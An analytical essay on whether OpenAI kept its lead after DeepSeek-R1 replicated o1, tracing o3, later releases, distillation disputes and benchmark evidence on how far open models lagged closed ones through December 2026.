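# Did OpenAI stay ahead of the laboratories that copied o1? o3, later releases and the open models that followed

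## How o1 was copied and why o3 entered the argument

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and the finished o1 that December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a much smaller laboratory in Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1 on several tests. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Many observers concluded that a lead built on secret methods does not last. Others answered that DeepSeek had caught up with a model OpenAI had already surpassed, since OpenAI had announced the stronger o3 a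 month before R1 appeared.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

People could already get an ordinary language model to work step by step by asking it to, but OpenAI trained o1 to do so. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to break problems into parts, correct its own mistakes and change approach when one was failing. The post also included two plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam. Accuracy rose as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning, and also as the model used more computation on each answer (test-time compute). Both plots had a logarithmic axis, so a steady rise means that each further gain requires multiplying the computation. On the 2024 AIME papers, GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model of the time, got 9.3% of answers right on a single attempt, o1-preview got 44.6%,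 and the still unreleased o1 got 74.4%.

OpenAI did not publish o1's training recipe. It also hid the raw chains of thought and gave users a summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and being able to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning. The competitive concern was reasonable, because a rival that collects another model's full reasoning can train its own model on the text, a practice called distillation, and skip part of the work.

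### What DeepSeek built

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described their own recipe in some detail in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, an ordinary language model, and first used reinforcement learning alone to train an experimental version, R1-Zero. The model wrote sixteen answers to each question, and a program rewarded each answer for a correct final result and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. An algorithm called GRPO then scored each answer relative to its group, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the answer's reward. If four of the sixteen answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the paper's first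 version), but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. R1 itself was trained in four stages. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then ran reinforcement learning as before, with a small extra reward for keeping to one language. Next they used the resulting model to generate answers in bulk, kept only the correct ones (about 600,000 examples), added some 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and the like, and retrained the base model on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correctness.

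The table compares R1's scores with OpenAI's. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a programming-contest site whose ratings work like chess ratings. The first two columns come from OpenAI's September post and the last two from *DeepSeek-R1*.

| | o1-preview | o1, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% right, one attempt) | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
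| GPQA Diamond (% right, one attempt) | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |

On mathematics, R1 and the December o1 were level, since the 0.6-point difference is less than a tenth of a question on a fifteen-question paper. On science questions, R1 scored below even o1-preview. The Codeforces ratings should be compared cautiously because the two companies simulated contests differently; DeepSeek's paper gives the September o1 a rating of 1,843, while OpenAI gave it 1,673. DeepSeek also took its December o1 figures from OpenAI's official reports because its researchers had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so nobody ran the two models under the same conditions. Of the eleven rows in DeepSeek's table with a figure for o1, R1 was ahead in five. It trailed badly on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (30.1% against 47.0%), and clearly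 on Aider, a test of code editing (53.3% against 61.7%). The claim that R1 "matched o1" is therefore fair for contest mathematics and programming but generous for the rest.

Replicators, meaning outside models that reach an earlier model's performance through their developers' own training, appeared before R1. DeepSeek's smaller R1-Lite-Preview, released in November 2024, scored 52.5% on AIME against o1-preview's 44.6%, though it was behind on GPQA Diamond, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On AIME alone, o1-preview's score had gone unmatched for only about two months. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 50.0% on AIME but only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's tests. Google was also offering a closed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, while R1's release was still in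 the news.

### The argument from fast copying

Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. OpenAI kept its method for training o1 secret, partly to protect its competitive position.
2. Within 130 days of o1-preview, a laboratory with far smaller resources had matched o1 and published a method that worked.
3. Nothing made o1 unusually easy to copy, so rivals will match later secrets about as fast.
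4. Secret methods therefore give no lasting lead.

The low cost made the second step more striking. Guo and colleagues estimated that the computation for R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the base model, which reportedly cost about $5.5 million to train. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (word fragments) for R1, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

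How much of this was copying is less clear than the dates suggest. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, an essay published in the newsletter Second Thoughts soon after the release, guessed that DeepSeek began in earnest only after OpenAI's September announcement. But it also cited AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's point that DeepSeek's 2024 papers show it was already pursuing reasoning through reinforcement learning. One of those papers introduced GRPO. Some of what looks like imitation was probably parallel work that OpenAI's announcement sped up.

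Hendrycks thought the announcement was what helped other laboratories most, because it proved that the approach worked and led them to form teams to replicate it. This supports the argument, since a company cannot sell a reasoning model without revealing that reasoning models work, which is part of the secret. He also suspected that details had leaked through conversation in San Francisco, including which research directions to avoid, such as Monte Carlo tree search (a method that explores many branching solutions). DeepSeek's own account fits that suspicion less well. Its researchers reported that they tried both Monte Carlo tree search and reward models that score each step of a solution, and that both failed, so they seem to have learned this from their own experiments rather than from leaks.

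Another possibility is that DeepSeek trained on o1's outputs. Second Thoughts repeated a rumour that DeepSeek had obtained raw chains of thought from o1, but called it unsubstantiated. It also cited a press report that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken OpenAI data without permission. In the revised version of their paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but denied adding such text on purpose. They gave the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1-preview, so any OpenAI text in that data should come from earlier models. The cutoff does not show what data went into the later stages of training, though the paper attributes the first chains of thought to R1-Zero and describes how human annotators and another DeepSeek model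 rewrote them. The role of distillation matters more for policy than for the dates, because a leader could lengthen its lead by guarding its outputs better only if distillation contributed substantially.

The third step is the weakest. Second Thoughts quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who thought R1 had arrived at a "crossover point" when reasoning training was new and everyone was spending little on it, so any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected this to end quickly as the leaders spent more. If he was right, the speed at which o1 was copied is a poor guide to the speed of later copying, because the first step of a new method is the cheapest to match. Second Thoughts concluded that the evidence had shifted toward large leads being hard to keep, but allowed that the move to reasoning models might be temporarily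 exaggerating the effect.

### The reply from o3

OpenAI presented early test results for o3 on 20 December 2024, at the end of a twelve-day series of launches, in an event the programmer Simon Willison covered in *Live blog* (2024). This was 99 days after o1-preview and 31 days before R1. It allowed the reply that DeepSeek had reached o1, but o1 was no longer OpenAI's best model. Second Thoughts wrote that R1 was no true match for o1, "let alone the upcoming o3".

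When R1 came out, OpenAI had announced o3 and the smaller o3-mini but had released neither to the public. Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils o3 Model Family* reported that OpenAI was taking applications for outside safety testing until 10 January 2025, and that it expected to release o3-mini around the end of that month and o3 soon after.

Anyone who makes this reply accepts that o1's method stopped being exclusive within months, but argues that a leader can stay ahead even if no single advance stays exclusive. The reply gives little support to secrecy itself. According to *Reasoning in High Gear*, OpenAI presented o3 as an evolution of the approach behind o1. If most of the improvement came from using more computation on a method that others now had, then OpenAI's lead depended on chips and money rather than on secrecy, much as Amodei's forecast implies.

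The reply also combines three questions that need different evidence. Whether OpenAI was ahead on 20 January 2025 depends on which models count. If only released models count, R1 was roughly level with o1 on reasoning tests, although the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged its output a notch below o1's and further below that of o1 Pro, a more expensive version. If announced models count, OpenAI was ahead, but the same rule must then apply to every laboratory and every model. OpenAI had published scores for the unreleased o1 in September, so R1 took 130 days to pass o1's first AIME score, rather than the 46 days counted from 5 December, when OpenAI published the finished o1's safety report. On GPQA Diamond, R1 was still about six points below the September score. If private models count too, other laboratories had them. Second Thoughts relayed a rumour from the policy writer Dean Ball that Google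 and Anthropic both had internal models at least as good as o3.

Whether OpenAI stayed ahead as rivals copied each step depends on a sequence of releases, so one announcement in December 2024 cannot settle it. The reply relies on the idea of a moving lead, which persists because the leader advances again before, or soon after, rivals copy each step. Rivals may match every model such a company releases without ever drawing level with it. Determining whether OpenAI had a moving lead requires checking what happened to o3 and the models after it.

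Whether such a lead matters is a separate question, because a company can be ahead for years without gaining much from it. A few months' head start on a chatbot may bring customers and revenue. It could bring much more if the better model speeds up work on the next one. In the extreme case, it could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

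### Time lag and capability gap

People who disagree about the size of a lead are often measuring different things. The time lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in performance between the two on one date. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level six months late, on a scale with no upper limit:

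- The leader gains 10 points a year: the follower is six months and 5 points behind.
- The leader gains 20 points a year: the follower is six months and 10 points behind.

At a steady pace, the gap in points is the lag in months multiplied by the leader's monthly rate of progress. If the leader speeds up, the gap can double while the lag stays the same, so the follower is keeping pace when measured in months but falling behind when measured in points. If the leader stops improving, the follower closes the whole gap within six months without speeding up.

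## The view that OpenAI kept moving ahead

On the day OpenAI announced o3, its researcher Noam Brown wrote on X that the company had announced o1 only three months earlier and that "we have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue", a line quoted in Goldman's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* (2024). His colleague Jason Wei gave a reason in a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My*. Wei wrote that reinforcement learning on chains of thought would be far faster than the older approach of pretraining ever larger models on text, which produced a new model every one to two years. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, told an audience at Davos that the company was already training o3's successor and that he expected even shorter cycles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is already training o4 and expects "another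 big jump in capabilities"*.

DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. If OpenAI kept releasing a better model every 100 days, a rival as fast as DeepSeek would match each model a month after OpenAI had surpassed it.

The three-month figure makes OpenAI look faster than it was. Zvi pointed out that OpenAI had presumably finished safety testing o1-preview before announcing it, but announced o3 before safety testing began. He put the true interval at four to five months. He also expected the next jump of that size to take substantially longer, because a new method yields its easiest improvements first. In addition, much of o3's gain came from spending more than $1,000 on some tasks, and OpenAI could not multiply that spending many more times. He thought the next jump might come sooner if o3 sped up OpenAI's own research.

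The writer gwern, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for o3. When o1 reaches a right answer after many false starts, OpenAI can delete the false starts and train the next model on the clean transcript. On this view, OpenAI could keep moving ahead while rivals saw only the models it chose to release. Mowshowitz considered the same possibility but did not know whether OpenAI had done it.

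### Why later steps should cost more to copy

Rivals who adopt the same method can speed up too, so OpenAI's pace alone does not explain why they would stay behind. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published nine days after R1, Dario Amodei explained it by spending, since models improve steadily as companies multiply what they spend on training. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He guessed that new ideas cut the cost of any given level of performance about fourfold each year, but said companies put the savings into stronger models rather than spending less. A rival's efficiency gains therefore help the leaders as well. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) likewise argues that companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can use DeepSeek's discoveries to train even more powerful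 models.

Amodei explained the "crossover point" by saying that the field occasionally finds something new to scale, and at first nobody has spent much on it. He wrote that every company's reinforcement-learning stage was still so small that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million produced "huge gains", so DeepSeek could build an o1-class model once it had V3. He considered V3 the company's real innovation and judged it close to American models seven to ten months older. He expected the crossover to end as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

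The claim about low spending is fairly well supported. DeepSeek's own figure for R1's reasoning training was $294,000, and the research group Epoch AI reported an estimate of about $1 million. Spending also rose at first much as Amodei expected. OpenAI reported in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* that it had used about ten times more training computation and still saw clear gains. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, if such jumps continued every few months, reasoning training would use as much computation as the largest training runs of any kind within perhaps a year. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year.

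A slowdown like that would lengthen the time lag even if the follower lost no ground in resources. Suppose the follower always has a tenth of the leader's training computation, both grow at the same rate, and every tenfold increase adds 20 points, as in Amodei's example:

- Computation grows tenfold every four months: the follower is four months and 20 points behind.
- Computation grows fourfold every year: the follower is about 20 months and 20 points behind.

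The follower's lag in years is log R / log g, where R is the ratio of the leader's computation to the follower's and g is the factor by which both grow each year. If better methods also make each unit of computation four times as useful every year, and both laboratories learn them at the same time, g rises from 4 to 16 and a 20-month lag falls to ten months. The capability gap changes only if R does. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He expected American export controls to widen that difference greatly in the next generation of computing clusters, which would increase R.

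If his argument is right, rivals should take longer to match o3 than they took to match o1, and longer still to match its successors. The release dates and scores under "How long open models took to reach each OpenAI release" test this. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each new generation, which is evidence against the prediction. The prediction also applies to any company with enough chips and money, including Anthropic, so it could come true without OpenAI staying ahead.

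In the comments on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader found it strange that Amodei's essay never mentioned R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, and asked whether the big laboratories already knew that this would work. R1-Zero suggests that DeepSeek could make discoveries of its own as well as repeat OpenAI's. It is weaker evidence against the argument about cost, since a discovery made cheaply at a small scale may still be expensive to exploit at a large one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that laboratories with the most computing power have also tended to innovate first, as with scaling laws and reasoning models.

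### Followers that stay close without passing

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, reached a similar conclusion. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) estimated that the best open models were about six months behind the best closed ones and saw no sign that the gap was shrinking. He thought a future lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely outcome. He compared open models with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together, so his estimate supports a lasting lead for closed laboratories more directly than one for OpenAI in particular.

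Lambert's main reason is that the leaders keep changing what counts as the frontier. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) traced the shift from chat, mathematics and simple code, just after ChatGPT, to complex programming and tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps. The leading companies are now starting on accounting, law and healthcare. To train a model for such work, a laboratory needs reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings where the model attempts a task and receives a score. According to Lambert, a few leading American laboratories pay "astronomical sums" for new environments and datasets, and the followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Anyone can also collect large amounts of code from GitHub, but data for specialised professional work is more private. He therefore expects open models to stay close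 in coding and to struggle more in the newer fields.

The discount market gives followers much of the same training material later, which explains why they stay behind but also why they stay close. Amodei's argument would suggest that the American companies' much larger resources should give them a growing lead, and Lambert was surprised that this had not happened. He wondered whether the cause was the logarithmic relation between computation and performance. In Amodei's hypothetical numbers, a company that spends ten times as much as its rival scores only 20 points higher.

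Lambert's version of this view also depends on the leaders finding valuable new work for their models. Many businesses would happily switch to a cheaper open model that did the same job. If models became about as good at coding as customers need, and the leaders found no new work of similar value, much of their revenue would depend on customer relationships and better products instead of better models. Lambert still expected OpenAI and Anthropic to become very profitable, but he described their position as precarious.

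### Learning from the leader's outputs

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is another reason the lag could persist. A laboratory cannot start until it can use the leader's model, and by the time it has collected the answers and trained on them, the leader may have a better model. If imitation were the laboratory's only source of progress, it would also stop improving whenever the leader did.

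The mathematics of some forms of distillation fits this view. In one form, the student model writes an answer and the teacher rates each token. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) explains that developers commonly train the student to minimise the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities for each next token differ from the teacher's. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so this training does not reward the student for doing better than its teacher. Outsiders generally cannot use this technique on closed models, because the companies do not expose the necessary probabilities. Outsiders instead train on the text the models produce, which is a cruder form of imitation.

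OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale. In a memo of 12 February 2026 to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using new, disguised methods to get around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In written testimony to the House committee, Yusuf Mahmood said that Google and xAI had made similar accusations, and he described R1 itself as a product of distillation.

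DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately training R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that denial does not cover the later models at issue in the 2026 accusations. Anthropic's figures come from its own monitoring, and they count conversations rather than measure any improvement in the models trained on them. Just Security, a law and policy publication, still treated the allegations as making it "clear" that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

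The most detailed attempt to judge the effect is Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share would make a negligible difference to its next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Ai2 used about 20 billion tokens of similar material to train its Olmo 3 model, so the larger amount could matter. But he noted that researchers have often found that training on a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly makes the student worse. He did not think distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities, or that anyone could easily convert its effect into months of lag.

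Distillation can also weaken the case for a lasting lead, because it lets a follower avoid some of the spending in Amodei's argument. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model on text that included R1's output before applying reinforcement learning. The model scored about as well as R1 and o1, and by Epoch AI's estimates its reinforcement-learning stage used a quarter of R1's computation or less. Nvidia had started from a much more expensive base model, so R1's output does not fully explain these results. Lambert points out that a laboratory that cannot buy enough chips can pay for a rival's model by the token, and that evading a ban on an online service is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

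A student model can also surpass its teacher. Once it has learned to imitate the teacher's reasoning, its developers can apply reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have found them. Lambert's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Opus. He believed Anthropic had achieved this largely by distilling Opus into it.

A follower's gain from distillation therefore depends on how much of its training is imitation, and that share seems to be falling. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, wrote that distillation is most useful when a laboratory enters a new field, such as advanced physics problems, and needs a first set of worked examples. The laboratory must then do a great deal of reinforcement learning, with its own model generating the attempts. He added that the strongest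 available model is often not the best teacher. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepted that frontier models' outputs give a follower an efficient start in reasoning, but strongly disagreed that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for those inside large technology companies.

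If they are right, distillation is a poor explanation for a years-long lag. Followers might still lag because they have fewer chips and buy their training environments later. In that case, a leader that guarded its outputs perfectly would gain only a little extra time.

### What the speakers stood to gain

Brown, Wei and Weil worked for OpenAI, which benefits when customers and investors expect it to stay ahead. Amodei runs one of its competitors and said openly that his essay defended export controls, partly because he thought the United States might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. A Hugging Face post, *Anthropic CEO*, objects that he dated Claude 3.5 Sonnet by its original version while crediting it with the strengths of a later one. If the objection is right, his estimate of a seven-to-ten-month lag is too long. The accusations about distillation also help OpenAI and Anthropic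 argue for restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

These interests are a good reason to distrust figures that only the companies can check, such as Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts. They matter less for the crossover argument, because DeepSeek's own reports support the argument's premise about cost, and anyone can compare its prediction with later release dates. Some speakers also made statements against their own interests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded after R1 that his company would have "less of a lead" than before. Lambert calls himself one of open models' biggest advocates and builds them for a living, yet he expects them to remain behind.

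## The view that the copiers kept pace

Eleven days after R1 came out, Sam Altman called it "a very good model" while answering questions on Reddit. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported his prediction that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". Most people who think the copiers kept pace would agree with this forecast of a smaller but continuing lead. They claim that followers improved about as fast as OpenAI did, so its lead never grew large enough to matter much.

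A close follower can also weaken a leader without passing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead* reports that in the same session Kevin Weil said OpenAI planned to show users more of its models' hidden reasoning, as DeepSeek already did, while still trying to stop competitors from reverse engineering the models. DeepSeek's next model, released four months later, is the other side's best example.

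### Eight points each

Artificial Analysis, a company, runs the same tests on all the major models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. On 28 May 2025 DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025) reported that the update improved on R1 by exactly as much as o3 improved on o1. The table adds the time between releases, counting o1 from 5 December 2024 and o3 from its public release on 16 April 2025.

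| | Earlier model | Later model | Gain | Days between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1: 62 | o3: 70 | 8 | 132 |
| DeepSeek | R1: 60 | R1-0528: 68 | 8 | 128 |
| DeepSeek's deficit | 2 points, 46 days after o1 | 2 points, 42 days after o3 | | |

This is good evidence of equal pace over one step. OpenAI gained a point every 16 or 17 days, so two points took about a month at that rate. It is not evidence that DeepSeek overtook OpenAI, because DeepSeek scored lower both times. A single step is also weak evidence of a trend, and because the index gives whole numbers, the actual gains could differ by almost two points.

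DeepSeek improved R1 without changing its architecture or training a new base model. Artificial Analysis concluded that DeepSeek could "so far" keep up with OpenAI's tenfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning. It added that this kind of training needs less computation than pretraining, which helps laboratories with fewer chips. If DeepSeek did keep up, the first step after o1 went against Amodei's expectation that each step would be harder to copy than the last. But Artificial Analysis measured DeepSeek's scores, not how much computation it used. DeepSeek may have reached those scores with better methods, or by training on the outputs of other companies' models. The improved version, R1-0528, also wrote 40% more text than R1 to complete the same tests, so some of the gain probably came from test-time compute.

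Most of the improvement was in a few subjects. R1-0528 gained 21 points on AIME 2024, 15 on a programming test, 10 on GPQA Diamond and 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists. If the index's seven tests count equally, those four account for more than seven points of its eight-point rise. A program can check the answers to these four tests, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

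### Why Zvi Mowshowitz discounted the update

Zvi, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, called the update solid for its price but "definitely not at the frontier". He trusted Epoch AI's independent tests more than DeepSeek's own. In Epoch AI's tests, R1-0528 scored 66% on a mock version of AIME, compared with 84% for o3. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, it scored 33%, well below Anthropic's Claude 4. DeepSeek claimed 81% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured 76%, only four points above its result for the original R1, a gain close to the margin of error. Artificial Analysis had found a ten-point rise on the same test, so the two testers disagreed about how much DeepSeek had improved as well as where it stood.

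The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quoted, used Epoch AI's results to estimate how far DeepSeek was behind the best American models. He put the lag at about four months on hard mathematics problems, five months on GPQA Diamond and eleven months on SWE-bench Verified, the test most like paid work. The mathematics figure means little because the leading models already scored close to 100%.

Zvi also took seriously the possibility that DeepSeek had distilled Google's Gemini. Users noticed that the original R1 wrote like GPT-4o and that R1-0528 wrote like Gemini, and Google had been letting users see Gemini's reasoning. Zvi accepted that distillation would not make R1-0528 less capable. He thought it would mean that DeepSeek could follow other labs, releasing models comparable to those of four to eight months earlier, but was at least a year behind in its ability to advance the frontier.

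Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator on DeepSeek, regarded R1-0528 as the model R1 would have been if DeepSeek had not rushed it out, and pointed out that it fixed faults listed in the original R1 paper. This explanation is more favourable, but it also weakens the comparison, because some of the eight points would then come from completing work left unfinished in January.

Zvi's last argument was that people would have been "screaming" if a cheap open model had really reached the frontier, but few users posted about the May update and Nvidia's shares rose. This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because Zvi himself attributed much of January's excitement to lucky timing, a free app that displayed its reasoning, and a misleading story about a six-million-dollar model. None of those factors applied in May, so even a very good update might have drawn little attention. He also wondered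 whether people were underreacting.

### A gap that OpenAI closed itself

Altman had also said on Reddit that OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy". On 5 August 2025, 111 days after o4-mini, the company released an open-weight reasoning model of its own, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's launch post claimed near-parity with o4-mini on core reasoning benchmarks. The tests it cited were:

- AIME 2024 and 2025, and Codeforces
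- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam
- TauBench, in which a model uses software tools to help simulated customers
- HealthBench, a set of medical conversations

OpenAI picked these tests, and o4-mini was o3's smaller, cheaper companion, so the claim did not amount to parity with OpenAI's best model. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and kept its weights private.

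The time open-weight models took to match o4-mini depends on whether gpt-oss-120b counts. It counts in a measure of what the public could download, but it should not count as a replication, because OpenAI trained it with techniques informed by o3 and its other internal models, which no outside laboratory could do. The gap between open and closed models depends partly on what the leading laboratory chooses to release openly, so a shorter lag does not necessarily mean that rivals have become faster.

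### What Stanford meant by "effectively closed"

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, stated that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". This is one of the best-known claims of parity, although it compares countries rather than laboratories. The evidence came from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Leaving ties aside, a model rated d points above another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. The last column applies that formula to the leads. The November row uses a weekly ranking in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

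| Date | Leader and follower | Lead | Leader's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B (best open) | 174 | 73% |
| February 2025 | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 (best Chinese) | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 (best open) | 49 | 57% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (best Chinese) | 39 | 56% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3 (best Chinese) | 39 | 56% |

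When Altman spoke of previous years, he probably had in mind a lead like GPT-4's in 2023. By March 2026, Arena's voters preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one only slightly more often than not. OpenAI's best model was rated 1,481, just 17 points above the best Chinese one. The claim that the copiers kept pace is fair if judged by what an ordinary user notices in one exchange.

However, the American lead grew from 5 points to 39 in the thirteen months after R1 matched o1, and was the same size in November. The same chapter of the AI Index reported that the gap between open and closed models had "reopened". Stanford HAI also expressed the 39 points as a lead of 2.7%, but this percentage is close to meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut it to 1.6% without changing any predicted result.

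Arena is also poor at detecting differences between models on difficult work. In November, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1,503, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Moonshot AI's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was rated a few points below its predecessor, although it did much better on other tests. If most visitors ask questions that both models can answer, their votes will depend largely on tone and presentation. Stanford HAI itself cited an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who found that companies can try out private variants on Arena and improve their ratings by training on its data.

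### GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and paid work

SemiAnalysis made a stronger case in August 2026, because it looked at work that customers pay for. It said that nobody had used the original R1 for anything economically valuable, but that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks (work in which a model uses tools over many steps) that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. It also reported that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

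SemiAnalysis bases its claim that open models take half as long to catch up in each generation as in the last on three periods. For each period, it chose an early closed model and measured how long open models took to match it on tests suited to that period. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first o1 model on a composite score, which put the original R1 12.1 points behind o1. In the agentic period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

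The halving depends on choosing Opus 4.5. SemiAnalysis started the period with that model because experts thought it was the first reliable agent, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, compared with 8.5 months for o1. The leading companies also sped up their releases, from one every 120 days in the reasoning period to one every 51 days. At those rates, they released about two models while open laboratories were catching up with o1, and three or four while those laboratories were catching up with GPT-5.2. Each release may have been a smaller improvement, but open laboratories that match a period's first model sooner are not necessarily closer to the newest one.

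Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this to Anthropic's better products, and noted that developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on tasks that closely resemble the tests.

### The forecast of parity on 3 December 2026

Around June 2026 a chart circulating on Twitter seemed to show open models about to catch up with closed ones. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) explained that the date came from a straight line through monthly figures for the best open model's time lag on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December. Jamie Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, which sells services for running language models and gains if customers think open models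 are good enough.

He did not take the forecast very seriously, though. He repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had barely changed, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown somewhat. Much of the apparent convergence on the index came from coding.

The projected date when the lag reaches zero also depends heavily on which models are used. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A line from V3 through V4 Pro reaches zero in September 2026, while a line from V3 through GLM-5.2 reaches it in the spring of 2027.

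The forecast was wrong on the date it set. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December using a related scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which makes models from different years comparable. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed one, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months.

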